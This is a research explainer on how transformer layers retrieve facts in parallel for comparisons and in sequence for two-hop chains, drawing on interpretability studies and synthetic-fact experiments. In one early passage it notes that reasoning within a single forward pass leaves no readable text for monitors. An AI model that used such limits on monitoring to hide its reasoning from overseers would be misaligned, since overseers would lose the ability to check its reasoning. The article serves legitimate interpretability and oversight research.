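# Parallel and sequential retrieval of facts inside transformers, and how layer order limits multi-step reasoning

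## How a transformer stores a fact and retrieves it

A transformer is the neural network behind almost all current language models. It writes text one small unit at a time, and for each unit it runs through a fixed stack of layers once, in order. A trained model stores many facts in the weights of these layers and has to retrieve them during that run. It can look up two people's birth years at the same time to say which of them is younger. But to give the birth year of someone's wife, it must first identify the wife, and by then it may already have passed the layers that store her birth year.

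Researchers study parallel and sequential retrieval in small transformers trained from scratch on invented facts, and in pretrained language models such as Llama and Qwen. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's output by its internal computations. It also matters for monitoring AI systems, because reasoning done within a single run leaves no text to read.

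### One run through the layers

A model given the prompt "The wife of Barack is" first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In this example, we assume each word is one token. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2 model and more in most newer ones. Each layer then updates the vector at every token position. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. A common notation gives the layer and then the token, so S[5, Barack] is the hidden state at "Barack" after layer 5.

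Each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information between positions: at every position it computes a weighted mix of the states at that position and at earlier ones, never at later ones. Several attention heads, each with its own weights, do this side by side. The feed-forward sublayer, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time and has no access to the others. Both sublayers add their output to the vector already in place:

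h(n, t) = h(n−1, t) + a(n, t) + m(n, t)

Here h(n, t) is the hidden state after layer n at position t, a(n, t) is the attention contribution, and m(n, t) is the MLP contribution. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the last position, "is", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If it has learned the fact, it assigns most of the probability to "Michelle".

One such run is called a forward pass, and the equation fixes the order of its steps. Layer n can use only what the layers below it have produced, at its own position or an earlier one. If layer 20 produces "Michelle", layer 5 cannot use the name, because layer 5 has already run. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the computation as a grid in which information moves only up to higher layers or right to later tokens.

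A transformer can pass a result from its later layers back to its earlier ones by writing it as a token. Once the model has appended "Michelle" to the text, the next forward pass feeds that word into layer 1. The states at earlier positions stay the same, because no position reads from anything to its right. A chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer, therefore gives the model another pass through all its layers with each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a computation with more serial steps than one pass allows has to go through the written text, where a human or another model can inspect it.

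### Recalling a single fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the most influential account of what happens in between. The paper studies GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). Each prompt names a subject and a relation and leaves out the attribute. In the running example, Barack is the subject, "the wife of" is the relation and Michelle is the attribute.

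Recall begins with enrichment, in which the early MLP sublayers add information about the subject to the hidden state at the subject's last token. To measure this, Geva and colleagues converted the state into a ranking of the vocabulary and calculated what share of the top 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". When the researchers set the output of ten consecutive early MLP sublayers to zero, the share fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention sublayers reduced it by less than 30%.

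Next, the last token takes in the relation and then the subject. Geva and colleagues found this order using attention knockout. They prevented the last position from reading chosen earlier positions over a window of adjacent layers and measured the probability of the right answer. Blocking the tokens outside the subject lowered that probability by 35 to 45%. Blocking the subject tokens lowered it by up to 60%, and this drop peaked in higher layers. They also found that the relation arrived before the subject in prompts with different word orders.

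In the final step, extraction, attention heads in the upper layers move the attribute from the subject's position to the last position. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention sublayer added an update whose top-ranked token was the model's final answer. Just before extraction, the attribute's average rank in the subject's state was about 1,000, and the attention update moved it to first, so the heads do more than copy. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, at least one head encoded the link between the subject and the attribute in its weights. Some factual knowledge is therefore stored in the attention heads of the upper layers.

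Enrichment largely happens whether or not a fact is requested. In "Barack's wife is", the position of "Barack" has no access to the later word "wife", so the early layers must retrieve any facts there without using the relation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team showed this directly by studying how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. For 1,500 athletes, layers 0 and 1 combined the parts of the name at its last token, MLP layers 2 to 6 looked up the sport, and a few attention heads, chiefly one in layer 16, carried it to the end of the prompt. By layer 6, the team could read the sport from the state at the name's last token with about 90% accuracy, and accuracy was only slightly lower when the model processed the name alone. When a prompt contains two names, the model can therefore start retrieving facts about both without information from the question.

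Facts that change over time complicate the three-step account. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) tested four newer models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the year decides between Real Madrid and Juventus. In early to middle layers, the year shapes the state at the subject's last token so that it favours that year's club over his other clubs. From the middle layers on, the last position also receives information directly from the year, and upper MLP sublayers turn it into a preference for the right club. For most prompts, both routes contribute, and their effects add up. The subject's state still has the same role as in the three-step account, but the upper MLPs play a larger part in choosing the answer.

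### Where the facts sit

Before this work on the route of a fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had looked for its place. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal and yields "Seattle". The second adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually destroys the answer. The third keeps the noise but restores a single hidden state to its value from the first run. How far the probability of "Seattle" recovers measures how much that state matters:

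effect = P(answer, with noise and one state restored) − P(answer, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last subject token, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP sublayers in the middle of the stack act as a memory. The state of the subject serves as a key, and the sublayer returns a vector with facts about it. They supported this conclusion by changing the weights of one such sublayer so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris.

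The successful edit was weak evidence of where the fact is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then edited each of them at several layers. If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, edits there should work best. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised that to 94.8%. Causal tracing identifies states that carry a fact on its way to the answer, but not the weights one would have to change to edit it.

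The role of the MLPs also seems to differ between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared several model families and found that in Qwen-based models, the attention sublayers of the earliest layers contribute more to recall than the MLPs do. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers a model that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right. It reports that restoring any single MLP layer had an effect of about 0.03 at most, while restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 together with the attention of layer 0 had an effect of 0.943.

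In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (June 2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg present the most detailed challenge to the idea that facts are stored at well-defined sites. They determined which layers a subject has to pass through before a model can give the right attribute, using 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first froze the state at her name after some layer and supplied it to all higher layers. The necessary processing of the name ends at the lowest layer where the model still answers "German" under this freezing. On average this was layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen, which is consistent with the early enrichment that Geva and colleagues described.

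They then removed layers below that point. To remove a layer, they fed it states from a run about another person, such as Bill Gates, while the remaining layers passed their output directly to one another. The search stopped when removing any remaining layer would lose the answer. The resulting paths had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial vector as one. A third of the paths in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one layer. When the researchers extended the search to higher layers, they found a second path for more than 80% of the facts. These paths were longer and ended much later, around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen.

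So no single layer holds the fact that Merkel's mother tongue is German. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this also explains the puzzle about editing, because an edit can succeed at any stage the computation needs, regardless of where the knowledge is stored. The late alternatives matter for chains of facts because a second lookup has to happen late. But the researchers found these alternatives by intervening, and they leave open whether a model ever uses the deeper layers for enrichment in an ordinary run.

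### Reading a hidden state, and testing whether it matters

The logit lens is the simplest tool for looking inside a forward pass. It applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state from any layer, ranking tokens as though the run had ended there. If "Michelle" tops the ranking for S[5, Barack], the name is readable at that point. The method needs no training, and the enrichment measurements above use a version of it. However, it can miss information in lower layers, which can encode it in a form that the output layer does not fit. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that in GPT-Neo-2.7B the logit lens gives nothing interpretable before layer 21. The tuned lens adds a small trained translation for each layer and recovers sensible predictions from those same early states.

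Researchers can also study a hidden state by inserting it into a different prompt. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs the model on a second text such as "Tell me facts about X", replaces the state at "X" with the one under study, and lets the model continue. The output then describes the state in ordinary words. When applied layer by layer to the last token of "Alexander the Great", the method produced first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally the king. Its main weakness, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, is that the layers above the insertion can add information. If the inserted state stands for Michelle and the model continues with "1964", the year may have been in the state, or the later layers may have retrieved it. The method can also miss information. Hochman and colleagues could recover the full name of a multi-token entity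 on only 13% of the main paths in Llama and 9% in Qwen, although all these paths led to the right attribute.

Many studies use a third kind of reader, the probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states. Like the other two readers, a probe can show that information is present but not whether any later layer uses it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) demonstrates this gap in two-layer models that learned to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover how many brackets were open at each point, with a correlation of about 0.67 in the harder versions of the task, yet deleting the directions that encode this number did not lower accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its opening partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while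 blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4. The model may still use the deleted information, since further interventions suggested that it helps steer attention earlier in the computation.

The same gap appears when a larger model makes mistakes. On one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe found the correct answer in the final layer in 74% of the cases where the model had just written a wrong one. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer states, but swapping those states changed the model's answer.

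Swapping states in this way is called patching, and causal tracing is one form of it. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, used patching on a task where the facts are in the prompt instead of the weights. They took the middle-layer state at the end of a prompt that asked for the city in a story and inserted it into a run on another story with a different question. The model then output the city of the second story, so the state must have carried the request, and the lookup must have happened in later layers.

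Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, use a variant of patching to map a whole circuit, meaning the hidden states and connections that causally produce an answer. They replace one input token, such as a relation, with another, record the altered hidden states, and insert just one of them into the normal run. They measure the strength of the connection by the share of examples in which the prediction changes. A change proves that the answer depends on that state but doesn't show what in the state matters, so they combine patching with the logit lens. An unchanged prediction doesn't prove that the state is irrelevant, because a redundant path like the kind Hochman and colleagues found may have supplied the answer.

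### Atomic and inferred facts

Nobody can be sure which facts appeared together in a pretrained model's training text. A model that correctly gives the birth year of Barack's wife may have chained two facts, or a sentence in its training text may have stated the answer directly. Wang and colleagues removed this uncertainty by training transformers from scratch on random, invented facts.

Their training data has two layers. An atomic fact is a single triple, such as (Barack, wife, Michelle) or (Michelle, birth year, 1964). An inferred fact follows from two or more atomic facts by a rule, which the model never sees and has to pick up from examples. For chains of two facts the rule reads:

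(h, r1, b) and (b, r2, t) imply (h, r1, r2, t)

If h is Barack, r1 is "wife" and r2 is "birth year", then t is 1964. The middle term b, here Michelle, is the bridge entity and does not appear in the question.

Wang and colleagues include all atomic facts in training but divide them into two groups. In-distribution (ID) facts appear both alone and combined into inferred facts, while out-of-distribution (OOD) facts appear only alone. Testing the model on new combinations of ID facts shows whether it has learned the rule. Combinations of OOD facts are a harder test because the model must apply the rule to facts it has never had to combine. Success on this harder test is called systematic generalization.

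In one experiment, an eight-layer model learned about 2,000 entities with 20 atomic facts each. After about 14,000 training steps, it answered over 99% of the training examples correctly, but its accuracy on new combinations of in-distribution (ID) facts had not exceeded 9.2%. After about 50 times as many steps, that accuracy rose to almost 100%. This kind of improvement, long after a model has fit its training examples, is called grokking.

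### Independent and dependent lookups

Both kinds of question in these experiments need two atomic facts. They differ in what each lookup has to wait for. "Who is younger, A or B?" is a comparison:

```
A ──> birth year of A ──┐
                        ├──> compare ──> answer
B ──> birth year of B ──┘
```

"When was A's wife born?" is a composition:

```
A ──> wife of A ──> her birth year ──> answer
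```

When a model compares the birth years of A and B, neither lookup depends on the other. The same early layers can retrieve A's birth year at A's position and B's at B's position, and a later layer compares them. If one lookup takes k layers, both together still take k, and the model needs only one stored copy of each fact.

The two lookups must run in sequence, because the second can start only above the layer where the wife's identity becomes available. If each lookup takes k layers, the two together need 2k. The model must also be able to retrieve Michelle's birth year in later layers. Experiments on single facts show that when a prompt names her outright, the model retrieves facts about her in its early layers. When she is instead the unstated result of a first lookup, her identity emerges above some or all of those layers, and the forward pass cannot return to them.

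## Parallel retrieval: comparing two facts

Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on comparison questions and found that it learned to look up both facts in the same layers. It could also compare facts that had appeared only individually in training, whereas the same kind of model never learned to chain such facts together.

### The task

The model has eight layers and follows GPT-2's design. The invented world contains 1,000 entities, each with 20 attributes, such as age. Each attribute takes one of 20 ordered values, assigned at random. This gives 20,000 atomic facts, 90% of them in-distribution and 10% out-of-distribution. The model trains on all of these facts, but its training comparisons use only the in-distribution ones.

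Each attribute has three labels for the outcome of a comparison. For age, they are "younger", "contemporary" and "older". Three rules determine the label:

```
(e1, a, v1) and (e2, a, v2) and v1 < v2   imply   (a, e1, e2, a<)
(e1, a, v1) and (e2, a, v2) and v1 = v2   imply   (a, e1, e2, a=)
(e1, a, v1) and (e2, a, v2) and v1 > v2   imply   (a, e1, e2, a>)
```

Here e1 and e2 are the entities, a is the attribute, v1 and v2 are the values, and a<, a= and a> are the labels. If A has age 4 on the scale of 20 and B has age 11, the first rule yields "younger". In a comparison, the model's input is the attribute, the first entity and the second entity, in that order, without the rules or the two values. The model has to predict the label.

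In the main run, the training data held about 130,000 comparisons, or 7.2 for every ID atomic fact. That is less than 1% of the possible comparisons between ID facts. The model learned to answer new comparisons through grokking, as it shifted from memorized answers to a circuit that reuses stored facts. Its accuracy then rose on comparisons of OOD facts as well, but on two-hop chains, OOD accuracy was still zero after two million training steps. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison experiment with 3.6 to 12.6 comparisons per fact, and the model generalized sooner at higher ratios.

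### One question through the layers

Suppose the question is "age, A, B". Logit lens readings and causal tracing give the following picture of the trained model:

| | Position of "age" | Position of A | Position of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | age | A | B |
| After layer 5 | | 4 | 11 |
| After layer 7 | younger, contemporary, older | | |
| After layer 8 | | | younger |

In layers 0 to 5, the model retrieves A's age at A's position and B's age at B's position, so the values are readable at S[5, A] and S[5, B]. Separately, it prepares the three possible labels at the attribute's position, in S[7, age]. Layers 5 to 8 compare the two values and pick the matching label. The model must produce the answer at the last position, B, so attention must move A's value and the labels there.

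Because "age" comes first in the question, both entity positions can attend to it and retrieve the right attribute at once. If the attribute came last, the early layers at A and B would have no information about which of the 20 facts was needed.

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines the comparison step more closely in a language model that compares two numbers written in its prompt. The model copies information about the first number to the position of the second and adds the two representations. MLP neurons then compare the numbers, with each neuron covering only certain ranges. The model retrieves no facts in this task, but the layout is similar in that it collects both values at the later position before comparing them.

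The evidence for parallel lookup comes from the causal tracing. The state at A cannot depend on B, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The state at B could have depended on A, for instance if the model treated the pair as a unit and recalled a memorized answer. Wang and colleagues patched in states from runs with another entity in A's place and checked whether the top-ranked token at S[5, B] changed. In the model after grokking, S[5, B] did not depend on A. Each lookup therefore uses its own entity and the attribute, and neither needs the other's result. The test would miss a weak influence that leaves the same value ranked first.

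Tracing the model at several stages of training showed that the three labels were readable at S[7, age] throughout grokking. The two values became readable only gradually, while the connections from S[5, A] and S[7, age] to the final answer grew much stronger.

### Why facts learned alone can take part

This circuit reads an entity's value only in the lower layers. If the model stores an OOD fact there along with the ID facts, the same lookup can retrieve it, and one copy is enough for every comparison that uses the fact. The upper layers instead need the order of the 20 values. All 20 occur in the training comparisons, so the upper layers have been trained on any value that an OOD fact supplies, even though the entity paired with that value is new.

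Wang and colleagues measured the connections in the circuit, the readable values and the OOD accuracy, and inferred that the model stores its facts only in the lower layers. The OOD result partly supports this inference. The model could compare OOD facts even though no training comparison would have led it to copy them into the upper layers, so comparison does not require a second copy. The model might still hold spare copies of some facts, like the redundant paths that Hochman and colleagues found in Llama and Qwen. The logit lens cannot show whether it does, because models can represent intermediate results in directions that do not correspond to any token in the vocabulary, as Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*.

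The OOD result has held up in a stricter test. Wang and colleagues divided the facts at random, so an entity whose age was OOD could still appear in training comparisons of height. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) divided the entities instead, and kept 100 of 1,000 out of all training comparisons. Their 12-layer model had to name the entity with the highest or lowest value among three. With 12.6 training comparisons per atomic fact, it answered 91% of questions about held-out entities correctly. Under the same design, accuracy on two-hop chains was 0%. Causal tracing of the comparison model found the states that mattered for the answer mostly in layers 1 to 7, which fits early retrieval followed by a comparison.

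Independent lookups make it possible to solve a task in parallel, but whether a network learns a solution that transfers still depends on the training data and the architecture. With 3.6 comparisons per fact, the curve that Pengmei and colleagues fitted to their results levelled off at about 60% accuracy on highest-of-three questions. They also trained a Mamba model with the same number of parameters. Mamba has no attention and instead carries a running summary from token to token. On comparisons of five entities, it answered perfectly for the entities it had practised with and scored near zero on the held-out ones.

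### Working out values that nobody stated

Wang and colleagues also built a harder version, in which the model never sees the OOD values at all. They removed the OOD atomic facts from training and added a random 3% of the comparisons between ID and OOD entities. The model then had to compare two OOD entities with each other. For example, it might have to conclude that A is younger than B from these facts:

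1. A is younger than C (a training comparison).
2. C has age 8 and D has age 9, so C is younger than D.
3. D is younger than B (a training comparison).

Finding such a proof requires searching for the two linking entities, C and D, and nothing in the question identifies them. On average, each entity in the question appears in more than 50 training facts, and each linking entity appears in more than 900. The training set holds 563,000 facts: 18,000 atomic facts, 437,000 comparisons between ID entities and 108,000 comparisons between ID and OOD entities.

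The trained model answered 99.3% of the test questions correctly, where guessing would give 33.3%. Wang and colleagues also gave the facts as text to two language models of the time, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored between 11.3% and 37.3% depending on the set-up. Those scores are now only of historical interest, and the comparison was uneven because the small model had trained on the facts at length, while the language models had to find them in a long prompt.

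The small model had the same circuit as in the simple task and did not search for proofs when it answered. It could also state most of the OOD values when asked for them directly. Training had turned the comparisons into values stored in its weights. If B is older than someone aged 11 and younger than someone aged 13, B must be 12, and a single "contemporary" comparison is enough to give the value. With about 54 comparisons for each OOD entity and attribute, the training data often determine the exact value. A question that seems to need three linked steps then takes two parallel lookups and a comparison.

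Research on transitive inference, the ability to conclude that A comes before C from "A before B" and "B before C", suggests the same. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) contrasts two strategies. One chains the given comparisons, which takes more steps the farther apart two items are. The other places all items on a line and compares their positions, which takes a single step at any distance. Under simple assumptions about noise, accuracy falls with distance when chaining but rises with distance when comparing positions.

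Small transformers also behave as if they compare items by their positions on a line. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) reports a model trained only on the order of neighbouring items in a series of seven. It answered above chance at every distance and did better on pairs that were further apart. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026), models with the same kind of training arranged the items along one dimension and were more confident about distant pairs, even when they answered all pairs correctly. These models never received a numerical value for any item, whereas the model of Wang and colleagues had an easier task because it was given the values of 90% of the entities, which fixed the scale.

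### Shallow solutions to serial problems

Wang and colleagues liken their parallel circuit to an earlier result about problems that look as though they need one step after another. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied machines that read a sequence of inputs and update a state after each one:

q(t) = δ(q(t−1), σ(t))

Here q(t) is the state after t inputs, σ(t) is the latest input, and δ is the update rule. A simple case is parity, where the state is a single bit and each input either flips it or leaves it alone. Applying the rule to one input at a time takes 100 steps for 100 inputs. Liu and colleagues call a network a shortcut if it gives the same results with a depth that grows more slowly than the number of inputs.

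Parity has a single-layer shortcut. Attention adds up the flips at all positions in parallel, and the MLP checks whether the sum is odd, so the network doesn't need to compute the machine's intermediate states. Another construction works for every machine with a finite number of states. The network combines the updates in neighbouring pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, covering 100 inputs in seven rounds. In this construction, the hidden states represent whole update rules, which map each possible starting state to the state where it would end up.

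Many machines allow a shortcut whose depth does not grow with the length of the input. Others, such as a machine that tracks arbitrary reorderings of five objects, have no such shortcut unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind.

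The analogy with comparison questions is loose. A comparison question only looks serial, because neither lookup needs the other's result, whereas each state of Liu and colleagues' machines depends on the one before. Their general construction applies in principle to chains of facts, with entities as the states and relations as the updates. But the network would have to represent the relation "wife of" as a table covering every entity, and combine it with another such table for "birth year". The size of the hidden state grows with the number of states, and the width of the MLP grows with the square of that number, so 2,000 entities would require a width on the order of four million. The shortcut saves layers by working out the answer for every possible bridge entity at once, which is practical for a machine with two states but hardly practical for a store of facts.

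The two solutions also differ in how well they generalize. The transformers that had learned parity made more errors when flips were more or less common than in training, and when the sequences were longer. Liu and colleagues attribute this to sums that the MLP was not trained on. The comparison circuit avoids this problem because its intermediate results come from the same 20 values in every question. If a held-out entity had a value outside that range, the comparison would probably fail too.

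### Telling whether lookups are independent

A lookup can start in the first layers if the question names both its entity and its relation. In questions with more than two lookups, the required depth follows from the longest chain, and the total number of lookups does not matter:

depth ≈ k × (lookups in the longest chain) + layers for combining the results

with k layers per lookup. Naming the oldest of five people takes five lookups but a depth of only k before the comparison. "Is A's wife younger than B's wife?" takes four lookups in two chains that can run side by side, so it needs 2k.

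This test is based only on the wording of the question, but a model may have stored the facts so that one depends on the other. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on invented biographies in which a person's company determined the city where they worked, then asked for both facts in one question. If every biography named the company before the city, the models answered well when they could give the company first and much worse when they had to start with the city. They had apparently learned to derive the city from the company. Models trained on biographies with shuffled sentences did well in either order. To establish that a particular model retrieves the facts in parallel, one has to intervene on one lookup and check the other, as Wang and colleagues did.

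Researchers have run controlled tests on some of the other kinds of question that have independent lookups. The table gives accuracy on people or entities that never appeared in training questions of that kind. "Written steps" means the model first writes out the facts it needs.

| Question | Study | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest or lowest of three (values 0 to 20) | Pengmei and colleagues | 91% | 96% |
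| Sort three entities (values 0 to 100) | Pengmei and colleagues | 18% | 92% |
| Whose birth month is later? (12 months) | Allen-Zhu and Li | 86% (guessing: 54%) | 99% |
| Whose field of study ranks higher? (100 fields) | Allen-Zhu and Li | 54% (guessing: 51%) | 99.6% |
| Difference in rank between two fields | Allen-Zhu and Li | 1% (guessing: 1%) | 98% |
| Which entity meets two conditions? | Pengmei and colleagues | 0% | 1% |

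Allen-Zhu and Li provide the strongest evidence that independent lookups are not enough to compare two facts. Their 12-layer model had learned the biographies of 100,000 people and could state almost every birth date and field of study. They fine-tuned it on comparisons among up to 50,000 of these people and tested it on the rest. It became fairly good at comparing birth months but learned almost nothing about the order of the 100 fields of study, which the researchers had ranked arbitrarily. In a larger version of the experiment, 2.5 million training examples barely helped.

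Questions about one fact caused similar trouble, so retrieving two facts at once does not seem to be the obstacle. After fine-tuning on 50,000 people, the model could tell whether someone was born in an even month 95% of the time. When it was asked for the remainder after dividing the rank of a person's field by five, it was right in 32% of cases, against 20% for guessing. In these tasks, the model has to retrieve the field and then apply further knowledge about it in higher layers. It can look up two facts in parallel, but it can apply this further knowledge only after the lookup. Once the model has written the field as text, it can start again from layer 1, and the difficulty disappears.

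The number of possible values may explain part of the pattern. Models learned to compare internally retrieved facts when there were 12 months or 20 values, but mostly failed when there were about 100. The sorting task strengthens this suggestion, because the first name in an ascending list is the one with the lowest of three values, which the same architecture could find when the values ran from 0 to 20. A hundred values form 10,000 ordered pairs, compared with 400 for 20 values, although 2.5 million examples should cover all of those pairs many times. The training procedure may also contribute. Wang and colleagues mixed facts and comparisons from the start and kept training long after the model had fitted the data, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li added the comparisons to a model that had already stored its facts.

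A parallel arrangement saves layers, but a model still has to learn every extra part of the question from examples. Chang and colleagues used random tables in place of facts and measured how many training examples a model needs to answer all new combinations of known parts. When the number of tokens doubles, a two-hop chain needs about 4.8 times as many examples, a parallel version with an additional lookup 5.4 times, and a three-hop chain 6.0 times. These factors stayed the same for GPT-2 models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues never trained their models on the individual table entries alone, so their results do not apply to OOD facts as Wang and colleagues define them.

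Questions that ask for an intersection, such as who was born in 1964 and studied law, also name all their inputs. But they ask for a person given the attributes, the reverse of how the training facts are stated. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could almost never find a person from their attributes unless the training text had presented the attributes first. In the experiment by Pengmei and colleagues, even writing out the steps did not help. The model could usually list the entities that met each condition, and did so perfectly in one format, but it then failed to combine the lists and pick out the one entity on all of them.

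### Longer names and real facts

In the comparison experiment, every entity, attribute and value is a single token. Real names usually have several tokens, which the early layers must first combine. Wang and colleagues tested two-token entities only on chains. The model still learned to combine ID facts, but learning took longer when more entities shared a first or last name. Allen-Zhu and Li tested comparisons on biographies with full names and varied sentences, which are closer to real text, and their results are weaker.

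Synthetic facts also remove most of the cues that real ones offer. When values are random, a model can't guess someone's age from their profession, which makes the results easier to interpret but less typical. A pretrained model might make a correct comparison by relying on the position of the names, how often they occur in text, or a related attribute. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tests for such shortcuts.

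Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, applied the training method to real facts from Wikipedia. Their comparison questions include whether two places are in the same country, which also requires two independent lookups. The original data set had about one inferred fact for every two atomic facts, far below the ratios in the synthetic experiments. They used a language model to generate more facts of both kinds, then trained GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, for hundreds of thousands of steps. It reached almost 100% on the comparison questions, ahead of GPT-4o and o1-mini, two much stronger models from 2024. Even added facts that were false often helped, because the model needed more examples of how facts combine.

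## Sequential retrieval: why a chain needs facts in two places

Transformers trained on comparisons can use facts that they have only seen alone. Wang and colleagues trained a model of the same design on chains of two facts, and it never learned to use such facts. They found that it failed because the second fact in a chain has to be available in the upper layers, but training on a fact alone puts it only in the lower ones.

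### The composition experiment

The invented world has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 facts, each linking it to a random entity through a different relation, for a total of 40,000 atomic facts. Of these, 38,000 (95%) are in-distribution (ID) and 2,000 are out-of-distribution (OOD). In the main run, the model trains on all the atomic facts and on 273,600 two-hop chains, or 7.2 per ID fact. There are about 722,000 possible chains of two ID facts, so training covers about 38% of them.

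A question consists of three tokens, h, r1 and r2, such as "Barack, wife, birth year", and the answer is t, here 1964.

The model grokked the ID chains, reaching almost 100% accuracy on new ones long after it had fitted its training data, but it stayed at zero on OOD chains. Larger models learned the ID chains in fewer steps but did no better on the OOD ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* with the same numbers of entities and facts, trained for 3.5 million steps, and got the same result.

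### One chain through the layers

Logit lens readings and causal tracing give this picture of the model after grokking:

| | Position of h | Position of r1 | Position of r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Barack | wife | birth year |
| After layer 5 | | Michelle | birth year |
| After layer 8 | | | 1964 |

The lower layers perform the first lookup at the position of r1, where both "Barack" and "wife" are available. Because no position can read later tokens, the model runs the same lookup here as it would for the single question "Barack, wife", and stores Michelle in S[5, r1].

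At the position of r2, the lower layers cannot yet use "birth year" because the bridge is not available to them. The relation remains readable in S[5, r2], and changing h or r1 does not affect this reading. The layers above then combine the contents of S[5, r1] and S[5, r2] and retrieve 1964.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, confirmed the role of S[5, r1] with a stricter form of patching. They moved this state from one chain into another and checked whether the model gave the specific answer that the new combination implies. For example, if the state represents Michelle and the second chain ends in "home town", the model should output Michelle's home town. The swap worked mainly at the position of r1 in the middle layers, and only after the model had begun to generalize.

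Zhang and colleagues tested the order of the two lookups by blocking attention in three adjacent layers at a time. When they kept the r2 position from attending to the r1 position in layers 6 to 8, accuracy on chains fell to nearly zero. The same block in the lower layers had almost no effect. For single facts, blocking attention from the relation to the entity lowered accuracy in the lower layers but made little difference in layers 6 to 8. The model therefore looks up Michelle's birth year in the lower layers when the question names her and in the upper layers when she is the bridge.

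The second lookup also forms later in training than the first. Wang and colleagues found Michelle in S[5, r1] from the start of grokking, but at first this state had very little influence on the answer. Its influence grew strongly during grokking, and "birth year" became easier to read in S[5, r2]. Before that, the model had mostly memorized its training chains by linking the three input tokens directly to the answer. Zhang and colleagues saw this memorization in a model after only 3,000 steps, where the answer became readable before the bridge had clearly formed.

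### Why one copy is not enough

Each layer has its own weights, so a lookup in layer 7 can't use a fact stored in layer 3. To recall Michelle's birth year both on its own and as the last step of a chain, the model has to store it twice.

Each ID fact is the second hop in an average of 7.2 training chains, and the model can reduce its error on all of them by adding the fact to its upper layers. An OOD fact is never the second hop of a training chain. When it appears alone, the lower layers have already retrieved the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only need to pass it on. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear map could predict the final state from the layer 5 state almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for chains.

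Wang and colleagues found that the model fails on OOD chains at the second lookup, since S[5, r1] contained the right bridge and S[5, r2] the right relation, just as for ID chains. They concluded that the upper layers do not contain the fact needed for that lookup. A further result supports this conclusion. A model whose upper four layers shared the weights of its lower four learned to answer OOD chains, although slowly.

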